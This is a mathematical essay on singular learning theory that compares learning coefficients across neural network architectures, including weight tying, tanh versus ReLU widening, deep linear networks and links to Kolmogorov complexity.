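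The prior affects λ only if it vanishes at the point in question. If the model is y = wx and the prior density is proportional to w², the probability that |w| < √ε is proportional to ε^(3/2), so this one-parameter model has λ = 3/2.

### Untying weights costs the full price

Some families do pay half a unit for each extra parameter. Take 1,000 independent inputs with mean zero and mean square 2, Gaussian noise of variance 1 and the true mean 2(x₁ + ⋯ + x₁₀₀₀). Let A use the same weight for every input, y = w(x₁ + ⋯ + x₁₀₀₀), and let B have a separate weight for each, y = w₁x₁ + ⋯ + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀. The priors are wide enough to contain the weight 2 in their interior. The divergences are (derived here)

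D_A = 1000(w − 2)² and D_B = (w₁ − 2)² + ⋯ + (w₁₀₀₀ − 2)².

Both models are regular, so λ_A = 0.5 and λ_B = 500. The emulation bound gives 0.5 + 999/2 = 500, which equals λ_B, so the constant 999/2 cannot be smaller. With a million data points, the complexity penalty λ log₂ n is 10 bits for A and 9,966 for B. The difference corresponds to the information that the 1,000 weights are equal, which the design of A already contains.

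With N inputs instead of 1,000, the gap is (N − 1)/2 and the ratio is N. Both the additive bound and the factor bound therefore fail for this pair, even though these are ordinary linear models whose parameterizations were not contrived to make the coefficients differ. Convolutional networks tie weights for practical reasons, applying one filter at every position of an image. A theorem that covers both tied and untied architectures therefore needs a constant that depends on how many weights are tied in one and free in the other.

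### The smaller family can have the larger coefficient

So far, the bound only limits how much more complex f can be in B than in A, relative to the number of parameters added. It does not settle whether f can be much simpler in B.

It can, and one extra parameter is enough (derived here). Let the data be numbers with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and true mean 0. Family A has 100 parameters, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and predicts the mean

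a₁² + ⋯ + a₁₀₀².

Then D_A = ½(a₁² + ⋯ + a₁₀₀²)², which is below ε exactly when the vector a is shorter than (2ε)^(1/4). These vectors form a 100-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(100/4), so λ_A = 25.

Family B has one more parameter, t, with the same prior, and predicts a₁² + ⋯ + a₁₀₀² − t². Setting t = 0 recovers A. D_B vanishes wherever |t| equals the length of a, which is a 100-dimensional cone in a 101-dimensional space. Away from its tip the cone is smooth, and D_B grows quadratically in the one direction perpendicular to it, so the local coefficient is 1/2. The coefficient at the tip is also 1/2. The coefficient therefore drops from 25 in A to 1/2 in B, and with N squares it would drop from N/4 to 1/2. Since B always has one more parameter than A, no function of the difference in parameter counts can limit the drop.

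The zero sets explain this. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the solution in A is a single point and the learner has to get all 100 parameters right. In B a negative term can cancel the others, so the parameters have to satisfy only one equation. The constant 0 is also at the edge of what A can compute, because A's outputs are never negative. If the true mean is ½, the solutions in A form a sphere of dimension 99, and λ is 1/2 in both families. Measured by λ, the constant 0 is therefore fifty times as complex as the constant ½ in A, and equally complex in B.

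This matters for the weight-refined local learning coefficient, which researchers already compute for transformers by freezing some of the weights and letting the rest vary (mentioned in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, 2026). The networks with those weights frozen form a smaller family inside the full one. Having fewer free weights can raise the coefficient. In the example, freezing t at 0 raises the local coefficient at the origin from 0.5 to 25.

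For many functions, this does not happen. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks whose activation functions are powers. Let k be the dimension of the set of functions that the network can compute. If the map from parameters to functions has rank k at every parameter that computes f, then λ(f) = k/2. The coefficient then depends on the set of functions and not on its parametrisation, so two such architectures that compute the same functions have the same λ(f), whatever their sizes. If A embeds in B and f meets the condition in both, its coefficient in A is at most its coefficient in B.

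Graziani's smallest example shows where this stops holding. The network computes b aʳ xʳ, with r at least 2, and every function it can compute has λ = 1/2 except the zero function, which has λ = 1/(2r). The likely exceptions are functions that leave part of a network switched off, because a unit's incoming weights don't affect the output when its outgoing weight is zero. These are also the functions one would want to call simple.

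### Complex parameters would give a bound in both directions

The sum-of-squares example would not work if weights were complex numbers. Algebraic geometers usually study the log canonical threshold over the complex numbers. It is the exponent with which the volume of nearly true parameters shrinks when the error is |g₁|² + ⋯ + |g_s|² for polynomials g₁, …, g_s in complex parameters. An ordinary complex parameter contributes 1 rather than 1/2, since |w|² < ε is a disc of area πε.

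For these thresholds there is a restriction theorem. As Mustaţă (2011), in *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds*, states it, restricting the equations to a smooth subvariety can lower the threshold or leave it unchanged but never raise it, provided that the restricted equations do not vanish identically. He calls it one of the more subtle properties of the threshold. His other rules give the complex version of the emulation bound, and the two together read

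lct_A(f) ≤ lct_B(f) ≤ lct_A(f) + (d_B − d_A),

where lct is the complex threshold and A embeds in B (the combination is derived here). So for complex networks, an emulation limits the difference in both directions.

In the example, both complex thresholds are 1. A sum of 100 squares has many complex zeros, such as a = (1, i, 0, …, 0), and they form a set with one dimension fewer than the whole space. This is still true after adding −t². Over the real numbers, the sum without the −t² term is zero only at the origin.

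Saito (2007) worked out this difference in *On real log canonical thresholds*, in reply to questions from Watanabe. He calls a polynomial g "ordinary" if its set of real zeros has dimension one less than the space, and "exceptional" if the dimension is lower than that. Ordinary polynomials have a real threshold of at most 1, while exceptional ones can exceed 1. Kim and Saito (2025) restate the bound for ordinary polynomials in *Subtlety of oscillation indices of oscillatory integrals of real analytic functions*. For a homogeneous polynomial that vanishes only at the origin, Saito's formula gives the real threshold as the number of variables divided by the degree. The sum of 100 squares therefore has real threshold 50, and halving this for the squared error gives 25 again. Restricting B to A turns an ordinary polynomial into an exceptional one.

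Saito also proves that the real threshold is never below the complex one. This gives a condition under which the missing converse holds (derived here). Suppose that the error is the square of a single polynomial g, and that g has equal real and complex thresholds in the smaller family A. Then, with rlct for the real threshold,

rlct_A = lct_A ≤ lct_B ≤ rlct_B,

and so λ_A(f) ≤ λ_B(f). The difficulty is checking it. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, remarked that real thresholds had received little study for systems of several polynomials, and a network with many inputs leads to just such a system.

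### Emulation with an error

An interpreter reproduces the guest program's output exactly, but networks of different designs often only approximate each other. For example, the ReLU function max(0, x) differs from its smooth substitute (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)) by at most (log 2)/β. With β = 100, the difference is at most 0.007, so the divergence is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, but it is not zero for any finite β.

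If the smallest divergence that B can reach is δ > 0, then f is not realisable in B. For every ε below δ, V_B(f, ε) is zero and the cost is infinite, so no exponent describes f. Aoyagi's definition still gives B a learning coefficient in this case, because it measures error relative to the best available parameter. But that coefficient belongs to B's best approximation to f, and it can be very different from the coefficient of f itself.

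The family of 100 squares shows how different (derived here). Take three true means, 10⁻⁶ apart:

| True mean | Best value A can reach | λ | Cost in bits at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10⁻⁶ | 0 | 50 | 705 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 705 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1/2 | 705 |

In the first row, the excess error over the best parameter is about 10⁻⁶(a₁² + ⋯ + a₁₀₀²) near the origin, which is a quadratic bowl in 100 dimensions, so λ takes its highest possible value. In the last row, the solutions form a tiny sphere. The coefficients differ by a factor of up to 100, but at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the volumes differ by only a few per cent. The divergence between neighbouring true means is 5 × 10⁻¹³, so a learner would need on the order of 10¹² data points before the difference began to matter.

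An approximate emulation does therefore control costs at a suitable tolerance. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and that φ(a) reproduces the function at a to within a divergence of δ, for every a near a\*. The square root of D is then proportional to a distance between functions, so errors add at worst, and the earlier proof gives (derived here)

S_B(f, ε) ≤ S_A(f, ε/9) + ½(d_B − d_A) log₂(1/ε) + C

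for small tolerances ε down to 9δ. Below that, the emulation guarantees nothing.

Taking better emulations and letting δ go to zero does not help either, because C depends on the emulation. In the ReLU example, a smaller δ needs a larger β, which makes the smooth unit bend more sharply at zero, so the curvature M can grow and C with it. To bound λ_B(f) using a sequence of approximations, one would have to show that C stays bounded along the sequence and that B computes f exactly for some parameter setting, since otherwise λ_B(f) does not exist.

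## How the learning coefficient changes when a network is widened or deepened

The emulation bound allows λ to rise by up to 1/2 for each surplus parameter. Whether the coefficient of a fixed function actually rises as the network is enlarged depends mostly on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. This matters for invariance because if enlarging the network raises the coefficient of some f without limit in one architecture but not in another, no additive bound can hold between them.

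### Surplus ReLU units cost nothing in λ

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, v·x + b), where v holds its incoming weights and b is its bias. If every input has length at most R and b < −R|v|, the unit outputs zero on every input, so its outgoing weights have no effect. These settings of v and b form an open set, so a prior with positive density there gives them some probability p > 0.

Now add one unit to a hidden layer of H units and draw its parameters independently of the others. With probability p the new unit is off, and the other parameters compute exactly what they would compute in the narrower network. Therefore (derived here)

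V_{H+1}(f, ε) ≥ p V_H(f, ε), and so λ_{H+1}(f) ≤ λ_H(f).

Widening a network cannot raise its learning coefficient. Each surplus unit adds at most log₂(1/p) to the number of bits needed to specify f to within ε, where p is the prior probability that the unit is switched off on every input. This bound is the same for every f and ε, so it is more like Kolmogorov's constant than anything the emulation bound gave. With one input between −1 and 1 and uniform priors on the same interval, p is 1/4 and each surplus unit adds at most 2 bits. With ten such inputs, it adds at most about 26 bits. In later hidden layers the incoming numbers are never negative, so negative weights and a negative bias switch a unit off even if the inputs are unbounded.

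The zero function is an extreme case. Suppose the hidden units have biases, the output has none, and the inputs are bounded. With probability at least p^H, all H units are off and the network computes 0 exactly. The volume V_H(0, ε) is then at least p^H however small ε is, so λ = 0. If the single output does have a bias, it must lie in an interval of length proportional to √ε once the other parameters are fixed, and λ = 1/2.

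For any function f that is not zero everywhere, the learning coefficient λ(f) is at least 1/2 at every network size, so it never reaches zero (derived here). This holds for any network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, with or without a bias. Multiplying all the output parameters by t multiplies the function by t, and the result stays close to f only when t lies in an interval of length proportional to √ε, which gives the bound of 1/2.

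### Adding ReLU layers

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove a bound that covers surplus layers as well as surplus units. They assume that the truth is itself a ReLU network with Gaussian noise. The learner has the same inputs and outputs, at least as many layers, and at least as many units in each corresponding hidden layer. Any extra layers are at least as wide as the last hidden layer of the truth. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the average free energy exceeds its unavoidable part, n times the entropy of the truth, by at most

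½ d\* log n + C,

where d\* is the number of weights and biases in the true network. C does not depend on n, though it may depend on the learner's size.

A true network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output has 61 parameters. The learning coefficient is at most half that number, 30.5, for any learner that meets the conditions. A learner with eight hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 7 million parameters. Half of its own parameter count would give a bound of about 3.5 million, but the bound from the true network is still 30.5.

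The bound is worse when the inputs are neither bounded nor non-negative. In that case, no open set of parameter settings makes a unit in the first hidden layer output zero on every input, so a surplus unit's weights to the needed units of the next layer have to be close to zero. Each of these weights adds 1/2 to the bound. In the example, the 995 surplus units of the first hidden layer add 497.5, and the bound grows with the width of that layer.

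The proof switches off the surplus units as above and makes each surplus layer linear. The same construction shows that λ itself cannot rise with depth. This result is derived here for networks with an output bias and a prior that is positive everywhere. If we insert a layer just before the output, it can map the previous layer's outputs z to Pz + c, where P is an invertible matrix with positive entries and c is a vector of positive biases. Since z is never negative, Pz + c is positive and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Replacing the output weights W by WP⁻¹ and subtracting WP⁻¹c from the output bias restores the original function. P and c can vary freely over an open set, so the new parameters add nothing to λ.

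The bound of 30.5 can be lowered to 28 (derived here). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the function, which gives one free direction for each of the five units. Aoyagi's formula for a single hidden layer, in which switched-off units contribute nothing, also gives 28 if the five kinks lie in different places. Each unit contributes 5.5, and the output bias contributes 0.5.

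### Surplus tanh units

The function tanh has no flat stretch. The unit a tanh(bx) is zero for all x only if a or b is exactly zero, so no open set of settings switches it off. Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out what this costs for a network with one input, H hidden units, one output and no biases,

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + ⋯ + a_H tanh(b_H x),

when the true function is zero. As Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates it, the coefficient is

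λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2), where i is the largest integer with i² ≤ H.

When H is a perfect square this equals √H/2.

A short calculation shows where the formula comes from (derived here, along the lines of Watanabe's upper bound). Write δ for √ε. In the Taylor series of the network, the coefficient of x^(2p−1) is a multiple of a₁b₁^(2p−1) + ⋯ + a_H b_H^(2p−1), and each of these sums has to be smaller than about δ. Suppose that all the b's are below δ^s for some s between 0 and 1. This has probability proportional to δ^(Hs). The sum for x^(2p−1) then has a typical size of δ^((2p−1)s), and bringing it below δ puts one linear condition on the a's, which they satisfy with probability δ^(1−(2p−1)s). If the exponent is negative, the sum is already small enough and there is no condition. The total exponent of δ is

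Hs + (1 − s) + (1 − 3s) + (1 − 5s) + ⋯,

with only the positive brackets counted. Smaller b's cost more in the first term and save on the brackets. The total is lowest at s = 1/(2i + 1), where it equals (H + i² + i)/(2i + 1), and halving this gives the exponent of ε. The calculation proves only that λ is no larger than the formula. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, resolves the singularities for a more general class of one-input models and obtains exact values, which reduce to this formula for tanh and the zero function.

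For a fair comparison, the ReLU network should also have no biases. If it has one input and all its incoming weights are positive, it computes zero whenever a₁b₁ + ⋯ + a_H b_H = 0. This is a single equation for any H, so λ ≤ 1/2. The network must always satisfy at least one equation of this kind to compute zero, so λ = 1/2 (derived here).

| Hidden units H | tanh | ReLU without biases | ReLU with hidden biases | Ceiling for tanh |
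|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 10,000 |

The tanh coefficient is far below its upper bound, but it grows without limit while both ReLU values stay constant. So the additive bound and the factor bound both fail between tanh and ReLU, two of the most common activation functions, even for the simplest possible function.

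Other smooth activation functions give local coefficients closer to tanh's. In Aoyagi's formula, the value for the zero function depends on the activation only through which powers appear in its Taylor series at zero. Sine and arctangent have the same odd powers as tanh, so they have the same local coefficient at the all-zero parameter for every H. The function eˣ − 1 has every positive power, and its local coefficient there is about 6.8 for 100 units, compared with 5 for tanh. The gap between these two coefficients grows with H, but their ratio tends to √2 (derived here from Aoyagi's formula). The additive bound therefore fails for this pair too, but the factor bound holds, at least for the zero function.

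With more inputs and outputs, only upper bounds are available. Watanabe notes that how λ depends on network size is unknown in general. For a network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, he bounds λ by H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1)) times a constant that depends only on M. When M is large, this bound is nearly proportional to H. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the bound is 13,737. If the incoming weights are frozen at random values and only the outgoing ones vary, λ is 500,000. Freezing weights therefore raises the coefficient in this ordinary network too.

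### What remains after subtracting the growth

The growth in tanh networks turns out to be nearly the same for every function. Suppose that f needs H\* tanh units, again with one input, one output and no biases. The surplus units can either copy a needed unit or keep their weights near zero. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* compares the two arrangements and finds that copying gives the lower (or an equal) coefficient for up to nine surplus units, and near-zero weights give the lower one beyond that. In the second case,

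λ_H(f) = H\* + λ_{H−H\*}(0).

Each needed unit adds 1, half a unit for each of its two weights, and the rest is the zero function's coefficient in a slightly narrower network. One more surplus unit adds only 1/(4i + 2), which vanishes as H grows, and therefore (derived here)

λ_H(f) − λ_H(0) → H\*.

A function that needs three units has a learning coefficient of 8 in a network of 103 units. The zero function has a coefficient of about 5.07 in the same network, so the difference is about 2.93. As the network widens, both coefficients go to infinity and their difference approaches 3.

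Widening a tanh network therefore produces the uniform shift that the commenter under Skalse's post expected. A theorem about differences λ(f) − λ(g) would have a better chance of holding than one about λ itself, but it can hardly be tested by comparing tanh and ReLU networks. A tanh network with a linear output layer computes an analytic function that is bounded over all inputs, while a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear one. Constants are therefore the only functions that both kinds of network can compute exactly on an interval of inputs (derived here), which leaves no second interesting function whose exact coefficients one could compare.

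### Linear and polynomial networks

If the activation function is a polynomial, widening the network eventually stops adding to the functions it can compute. With the activation x², 20 inputs and one output, every network computes a combination of the same 210 monomials of degree two. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* shows that the learning coefficient for the zero function is at most 105, half the number of monomials, at any width.

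The exact values are known for linear networks, whose units apply no activation function. With one hidden layer, 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no biases, Aoyagi's formula gives the zero function a coefficient of 5 for one hidden unit, 37.5 for ten, and 50 for twenty or more. The plateau is again half the dimension of the space of functions, which is 100 because a linear map from 10 inputs to 10 outputs is a matrix with 100 entries.

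Aoyagi also has an exact formula for any number of layers, and her 2025 paper concludes from such results that λ decreases as layers are added. For layers that are all ten units wide, the formula gives these values for the zero function (worked out here):

| Weight matrices | Parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27.5 |
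| 100 | 10,000 | 27.5 |

λ stops changing once there are ten matrices. In general, for layers of width d, it stays at d(d + 1)/4 once there are at least d matrices. The multiplicity still rises, from 1 with ten matrices to 901 with a hundred, so the log log n term of the free energy keeps growing as matrices are added.

The value at which λ settles in a deep network increases with the rank of the linear map. At width ten, it is 27.5 for rank 0, 32 for rank 1, 45 for rank 5 and 50 for rank 10. A single-matrix model of the same width is regular and has λ = 50 for every rank, so the preference for low-rank maps comes from depth.

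Widening the hidden layers removes this preference. If each has more than 20 units, the same formula gives a learning coefficient of 50 for every rank at every depth. So in a deep linear network, the coefficient of the zero function tends to 27.5 if only the depth grows and to 50 if the width grows as well. The second limit is the same for every function, so a bound between two architectures with this property would hold trivially.

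### Repeating the same weights

A network can also get deeper without gaining parameters if every layer uses the same weights. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* includes a two-parameter example in which every layer multiplies by the same 2 × 2 matrix W. This matrix has θ₁ + θ₂ in the upper left, θ₂² in the lower right and θ₁² in the other two positions. The network squares each number between layers. At θ = 0 it computes the zero function, and the paper's algorithm gives local coefficients of 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124 for one to five layers.

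All five values equal 3/4 divided by 2^L − 1, where L is the number of layers. The paper reports this pattern from its computations, and a scaling argument proves it for every L (derived here). Multiplying W by t multiplies the output of one layer by t, of two layers by t³ and of three by t⁷, because each squaring doubles the exponent and the next matrix adds one. When the entries of W have the permitted signs, the network computes zero only if W is zero. The divergence at depth L is therefore within constant factors of the one-layer divergence raised to the power 2^L − 1, so the exponent of the volume is divided by 2^L − 1.

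Here λ falls towards zero as depth increases, although the network never has more than two parameters. In deep linear networks of width ten, λ stops falling at 27.5. The effect of depth on λ at the zero function therefore depends on the activation and on whether the layers share weights.

### When a limit exists and what it can be compared with

The size-free coefficient of f, written λ_A(f, ∞), is the limit of λ_A(f, k) as the networks of design A grow, if that limit exists. It exists whenever each network is contained in the next and the extra parameters can vary over an open set without changing the function, because λ then never increases and cannot fall below zero. ReLU networks with biases and bounded inputs meet this condition. For them, if f is not the zero function, the limit lies between 1/2 and half the number of parameters in the smallest ReLU network that computes f. The upper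 bound resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with the smallest network in place of the shortest program.

Free padding in both directions even gives an invariance theorem (derived here). Suppose that every network of design A fits into some network of design B with free surplus parameters, and that every network of design B fits into some network of design A in the same way. Each limit is then at most as large as the other, so

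λ_A(f, ∞) = λ_B(f, ∞)

for every f that the designs realise, with no constant at all. ReLU networks of different shapes satisfy this. Networks twice as deep as they are wide and networks a hundred times as wide as they are deep have the same size-free coefficients, provided that width and depth both grow without limit, the output has a bias and the prior is positive everywhere.

The theorem covers little beyond changes in a network's width and depth. A dense network that imitates a convolutional one has to make many weights equal, and these weights add to its learning coefficient. A tanh network can't be padded without raising its learning coefficient, and its size-free coefficients are infinite, at least with one input, one output and no biases.

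The infinite limit is also of little use for understanding tanh networks in practice. In the calculation for 100 tanh units, the way of computing zero with the smallest exponent keeps the incoming weights below about ε^(1/42). At ε = 10⁻⁶ this bound is 0.72, which hardly restricts the weights. It falls to 0.1 only at ε = 10⁻⁴², and reaching that tolerance would take something like 10⁴² data points. There is no reason to expect the exponent 5 to describe the volume at the tolerances that real data sets reach.

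## Comparing complexity at a fixed error tolerance

Some of the problems with λ come from letting the tolerance go to zero. It can describe tolerances that no data set reaches, as with 100 tanh units, or jump when the true function barely changes, as in the family of 100 squares. Measuring the complexity S_A(f, ε) at a tolerance that the data can reach avoids both problems. S_A(f, ε) also stays finite when the family can only approximate f, as long as the approximation error is below ε.

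Two arbitrary families can still have very different complexities at a fixed error tolerance, as the power families did. But one half of Kolmogorov's theorem holds for this complexity. There is a universal family whose complexity exceeds that of any given computable family by at most a constant.

### Volume and prediction error

The cost matters to a learner because it limits how badly the learner can predict. *From SLT to AIT* proves this for networks that predict a label, 0 or 1, from an input, with a uniform prior over a cube of parameter settings. Let g be the function that the network computes at some setting. Draw another setting at random, and ask whether its log-probabilities agree with g's to within ε bits, for both labels and at every possible input. Write Ŝ_A(g, ε) for minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that they do. After N labels, the losses in bits satisfy

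learner's total log loss ≤ g's total log loss + Nε + Ŝ_A(g, ε).

Subtracting the entropy of the labels, which no predictor can avoid, from both sides gives the same inequality for the excess losses.

The proof starts from the fact that the probability a Bayesian learner gives a sequence of labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that the parameter settings give it. Settings that agree with g to within ε bits give the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that g gives it, and they make up a share 2^(−Ŝ) of the prior. The learner's probability is therefore at least 2^(−Ŝ−Nε) times g's, and taking −log₂ gives the bound. These steps don't depend on where the inputs come from, so the bound still holds if a network trained on outdoor photographs has to classify indoor ones. Watanabe's free energy formula, by contrast, assumes that all the data come independently from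 one distribution.

We can choose the tolerance that gives the lowest total. Suppose Ŝ_A(g, ε) is 10 log₂(1/ε) plus a constant, and N is a million. The best tolerance is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. For all million labels together, the term Nε is 14 bits and the volume term is 161 bits plus the constant.

A fixed-tolerance bound between architectures would also be useful here. If Ŝ_B exceeded Ŝ_A by at most c bits at every tolerance, B's guarantee would be at most c bits worse than A's, whatever N is.

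### Worst-case and average error

Bushnaq's volume counts only settings that agree with g within the error tolerance at every input, while the standard volume V_A counts settings whose error is small on average over the training distribution. For example, suppose a network has one weight w and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and let g be the function at w = 0, which gives both labels probability 1/2 (derived here). If the inputs lie between −R and R, Bushnaq's condition limits the product |w|R. Raising R from 1 to 1,000 shrinks the range of acceptable weights by a factor of 1,000 and adds about 10 bits to Ŝ, even if inputs near 1,000 never occur in training. If x can be any real number, only w = 0 qualifies and Ŝ is infinite. Bushnaq suggests leaving out inputs that the learner will certainly never receive, such as images above some brightness.

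He also asks whether Ŝ grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some exponent λ′, and guesses that Ŝ tends to be smaller than the standard cost. When g is the truth, it cannot be smaller (derived here). Let p and q be the probabilities that two settings give to the labels at one input, and suppose that log₂ p and log₂ q never differ by more than ε, with ε ≤ 1. The divergence between them, plus the divergence taken in the opposite direction, is

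Σ (p − q) log₂(p/q) ≤ ε (2^ε − 1) ≤ ε².

So every setting in Bushnaq's region has a divergence of at most ε², and

Ŝ_A(g, ε) ≥ S_A(g, ε²).

If both exponents exist, λ′ is at least 2λ. In the one-weight example with bounded inputs, λ′ is 1 and λ is 1/2.

A leading term of λ′ log₂ N is then at least twice the free energy's λ log₂ N. This factor of two comes from the proof and disappears when g is the truth (derived here). In that case, the loss of a setting in the region exceeds that of g by at most ε² bits per label, rather than ε, when averaged over the labels. Jensen's inequality then improves the bound on the learner's expected excess loss to Nε² + Ŝ_A(g, ε), still for arbitrary inputs. In the numerical example, a tolerance of 0.001 now gives one bit for the first term and 100 bits plus the constant for the second, compared with 175 bits in all from the original bound.

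### Mixing all computable families

Call a family computable if a program can draw parameters from its prior and calculate the resulting function to any requested accuracy. Number the programs, and let U be a mixture that first picks the i-th program's family with probability π_i and then draws parameters from that family's prior. Programs that do not define a family contribute nothing. The earlier argument for mixtures, with π_i in place of 2^(−i), gives

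S_U(f, ε) ≤ S_i(f, ε) + log₂(1/π_i), and so λ_U(f) ≤ λ_i(f).

A family with weight 2⁻³⁰ can therefore beat U by at most 30 bits, at any tolerance and for any function.

Someone else might choose different weights π′_i. If no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^c, no volume does either, and the two mixtures satisfy

|S_U(f, ε) − S_U′(f, ε)| ≤ c for every f and every ε.

Their learning coefficients are then equal. It is not enough for both people to give every family positive weight, because the ratios π_i/π′_i could grow without limit along the list.

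Kolmogorov complexity supplies weights that avoid this. Let K(i) be the length of the shortest program that prints the number i, on a machine where no valid program is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−K(i)) then add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality, so they can serve as weights. Changing the universal machine changes K(i) by at most a constant c, and so changes each weight by a factor of at most 2^c. Kolmogorov's invariance theorem therefore carries over to the complexities computed from these weights. Reimann (2020), in *Information vs Dimension*, adds that 2^(−K) is at least a constant times any computable probability distribution, so no computable choice of weights can improve on this one by more than a fixed number of bits.

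This is a two-sided invariance theorem for costs, but only for mixtures of this kind. Putnam's diagonal argument shows why nobody can train or even compute U.

### Every computable function has coefficient zero

U is so good that its learning coefficient is useless for comparing functions. For any computable function f, the list includes a family with no parameters that always computes f. Let π_f be its weight. Then (derived here)

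V_U(f, ε) ≥ π_f for every ε, so S_U(f, ε) ≤ log₂(1/π_f) and λ_U(f) = 0.

This requires only that the weights be positive. The functions people work with in practice are all of this type, because a computer stores every parameter of a network as a finite string of bits. The zero function and a language model with a billion parameters both have coefficient zero in U. With the weights 2^(−K), log₂(1/π_f) is the length of the shortest program for f, up to a constant. The complexity of f therefore affects only the number of bits at which the cost curve levels off, not the exponent.

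Murfet describes the same split in comments under *Proof idea*. When a learner mixes a countable list of hypotheses, Kolmogorov complexity enters the error bound only if someone uses it to set the prior weights. In a continuous family, such a prior would change the constant but not the λ log n term. Murfet concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is central to Solomonoff induction because the hypotheses there are countable, and he sees no clear reason to care more about a constant than about a term that grows with n.

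Which term is larger depends on how much data there is. Consider a mixture for coin tosses that gives weight 1/2 to a family whose bias has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and weight 2⁻²⁰ to a hard-coded fair coin (derived here). A coin with bias w near ½ has a divergence from the fair coin of about 2(w − ½)², so the uniform family contributes ½√(2ε) to the volume and the hard-coded coin contributes 2⁻²⁰. These are equal at ε = 2⁻³⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻¹². With n tosses, the relevant ε is about 1/n, so below about half a trillion tosses the complexity rises by half a bit each time ε halves, just as it would in the uniform family alone. With more data, the complexity levels off and the exponent becomes zero.

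The same happens with ordinary networks stored at finite precision. Murfet accepts that with enough data the posterior distribution would reflect the discreteness of the weights, but says that with far less data it can behave as if they were continuous. In an example derived here, the model is y = wx, the divergence is w² as before, and w can take only multiples of 2⁻¹⁵. If the true function is 0, the exponent is 1/2 until ε falls to 2⁻³⁰, which corresponds to about a billion data points. For smaller ε, zero is the only acceptable weight.

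### The cost that no computable family can beat

U gives an upper bound on the complexity. For a lower bound, let K(f; ε) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function whose divergence from f is below ε. The function f need not be computable. This is Kolmogorov complexity at a given precision, which *Extending the Reach of the Point-to-Set Principle* (2020) defines in any separable metric space, including function spaces.

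U gets down to this many bits, up to a constant, because the hard-coded family for g lies within ε of f:

S_U(f, ε) ≤ K(f; ε) + c.

No computable family can do much better. For families with Gaussian noise and a computable distribution of inputs (derived here),

K(f; 36ε) ≤ S_A(f, ε) + c_A + a term of order log log(1/ε),

where c_A is roughly the length of a program for A.

To prove it, we use the volume around f to construct a short description of a function close to f. With Gaussian noise, √D is a distance between functions, up to a constant factor. Let k be S_A(f, ε) rounded up, so that the volume around f is at least 2^(−k). A program can go through A's rational parameter settings and build a list of functions. It adds a function if the region within 2√ε of it has prior probability above 2^(−k−1) and the function is more than 4√ε from every function already on the list. The regions around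 the listed functions do not overlap, so the list has fewer than 2^(k+1) functions.

Some rational setting computes a function h within √ε of f. The region within 2√ε of h contains everything within √ε of f, so its probability is high enough for h to qualify for the list. Either h is on the list, or it was excluded for being too close to a listed function. Either way, some listed function lies within 6√ε of f, so the divergence is below 36ε. The factor of 6 leaves room for the program's rounding errors. Stating that function's position on the list takes at most k + 1 bits. The program also needs A, k and ε, which account for the remaining terms.

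*Compressibility Measures Complexity* builds a code for data on the same principle. It places a grid of reference distributions in the model and gives each one a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space close to it, so distributions with more volume around them get shorter codewords.

Dividing the inequality by log₂(1/ε) and letting ε go to zero removes every constant, including the one that depends on the universal machine:

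λ_A(f) ≥ the long-run value of K(f; ε) / log₂(1/ε).

If this ratio does not converge, the bound holds for its limit superior. Every function therefore has a lower bound on its learning coefficient that depends on neither the architecture nor the programming language. For a computable f, however, this lower bound is zero, because K(f; ε) never exceeds the length of a program for f. The bound therefore cannot explain why the zero function has a coefficient of 5 in a network of 100 tanh units and 1/2 in a ReLU network.

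### The bias of a coin

A coin shows heads with probability θ, and the learner's only parameter is the bias w, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. For θ strictly between 0 and 1, the divergence is about (w − θ)²/(2θ(1 − θ)), so λ is 1/2 for every such θ. Getting the divergence below ε takes about ½ log₂(1/ε) binary digits of θ. The length of the shortest program that prints those digits depends on θ.

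Let K_r(θ) be the length of the shortest program that prints a rational number within 2^(−r) of θ. For most θ, no program is much shorter than one that lists the digits. To prove this (derived here), suppose that K_r(θ) < r − c for some r. Then θ lies within 2^(−r) of a rational number q with K(q) + c < r. For a given q, the intervals of such θ, summed over all r, have total length at most 2 × 2^(−K(q)−c). Summing over all q and using the Kraft inequality gives at most 2^(1−c), which is less than 0.001 when c = 11. So for more than 99.9% of biases, no program saves more than 11 bits for any r. Letting c grow shows that almost every θ has some c for which K_r(θ) ≥ r − c for all r. Since r digits never need much more than r bits, K_r(θ)/r tends to 1 for almost every θ.

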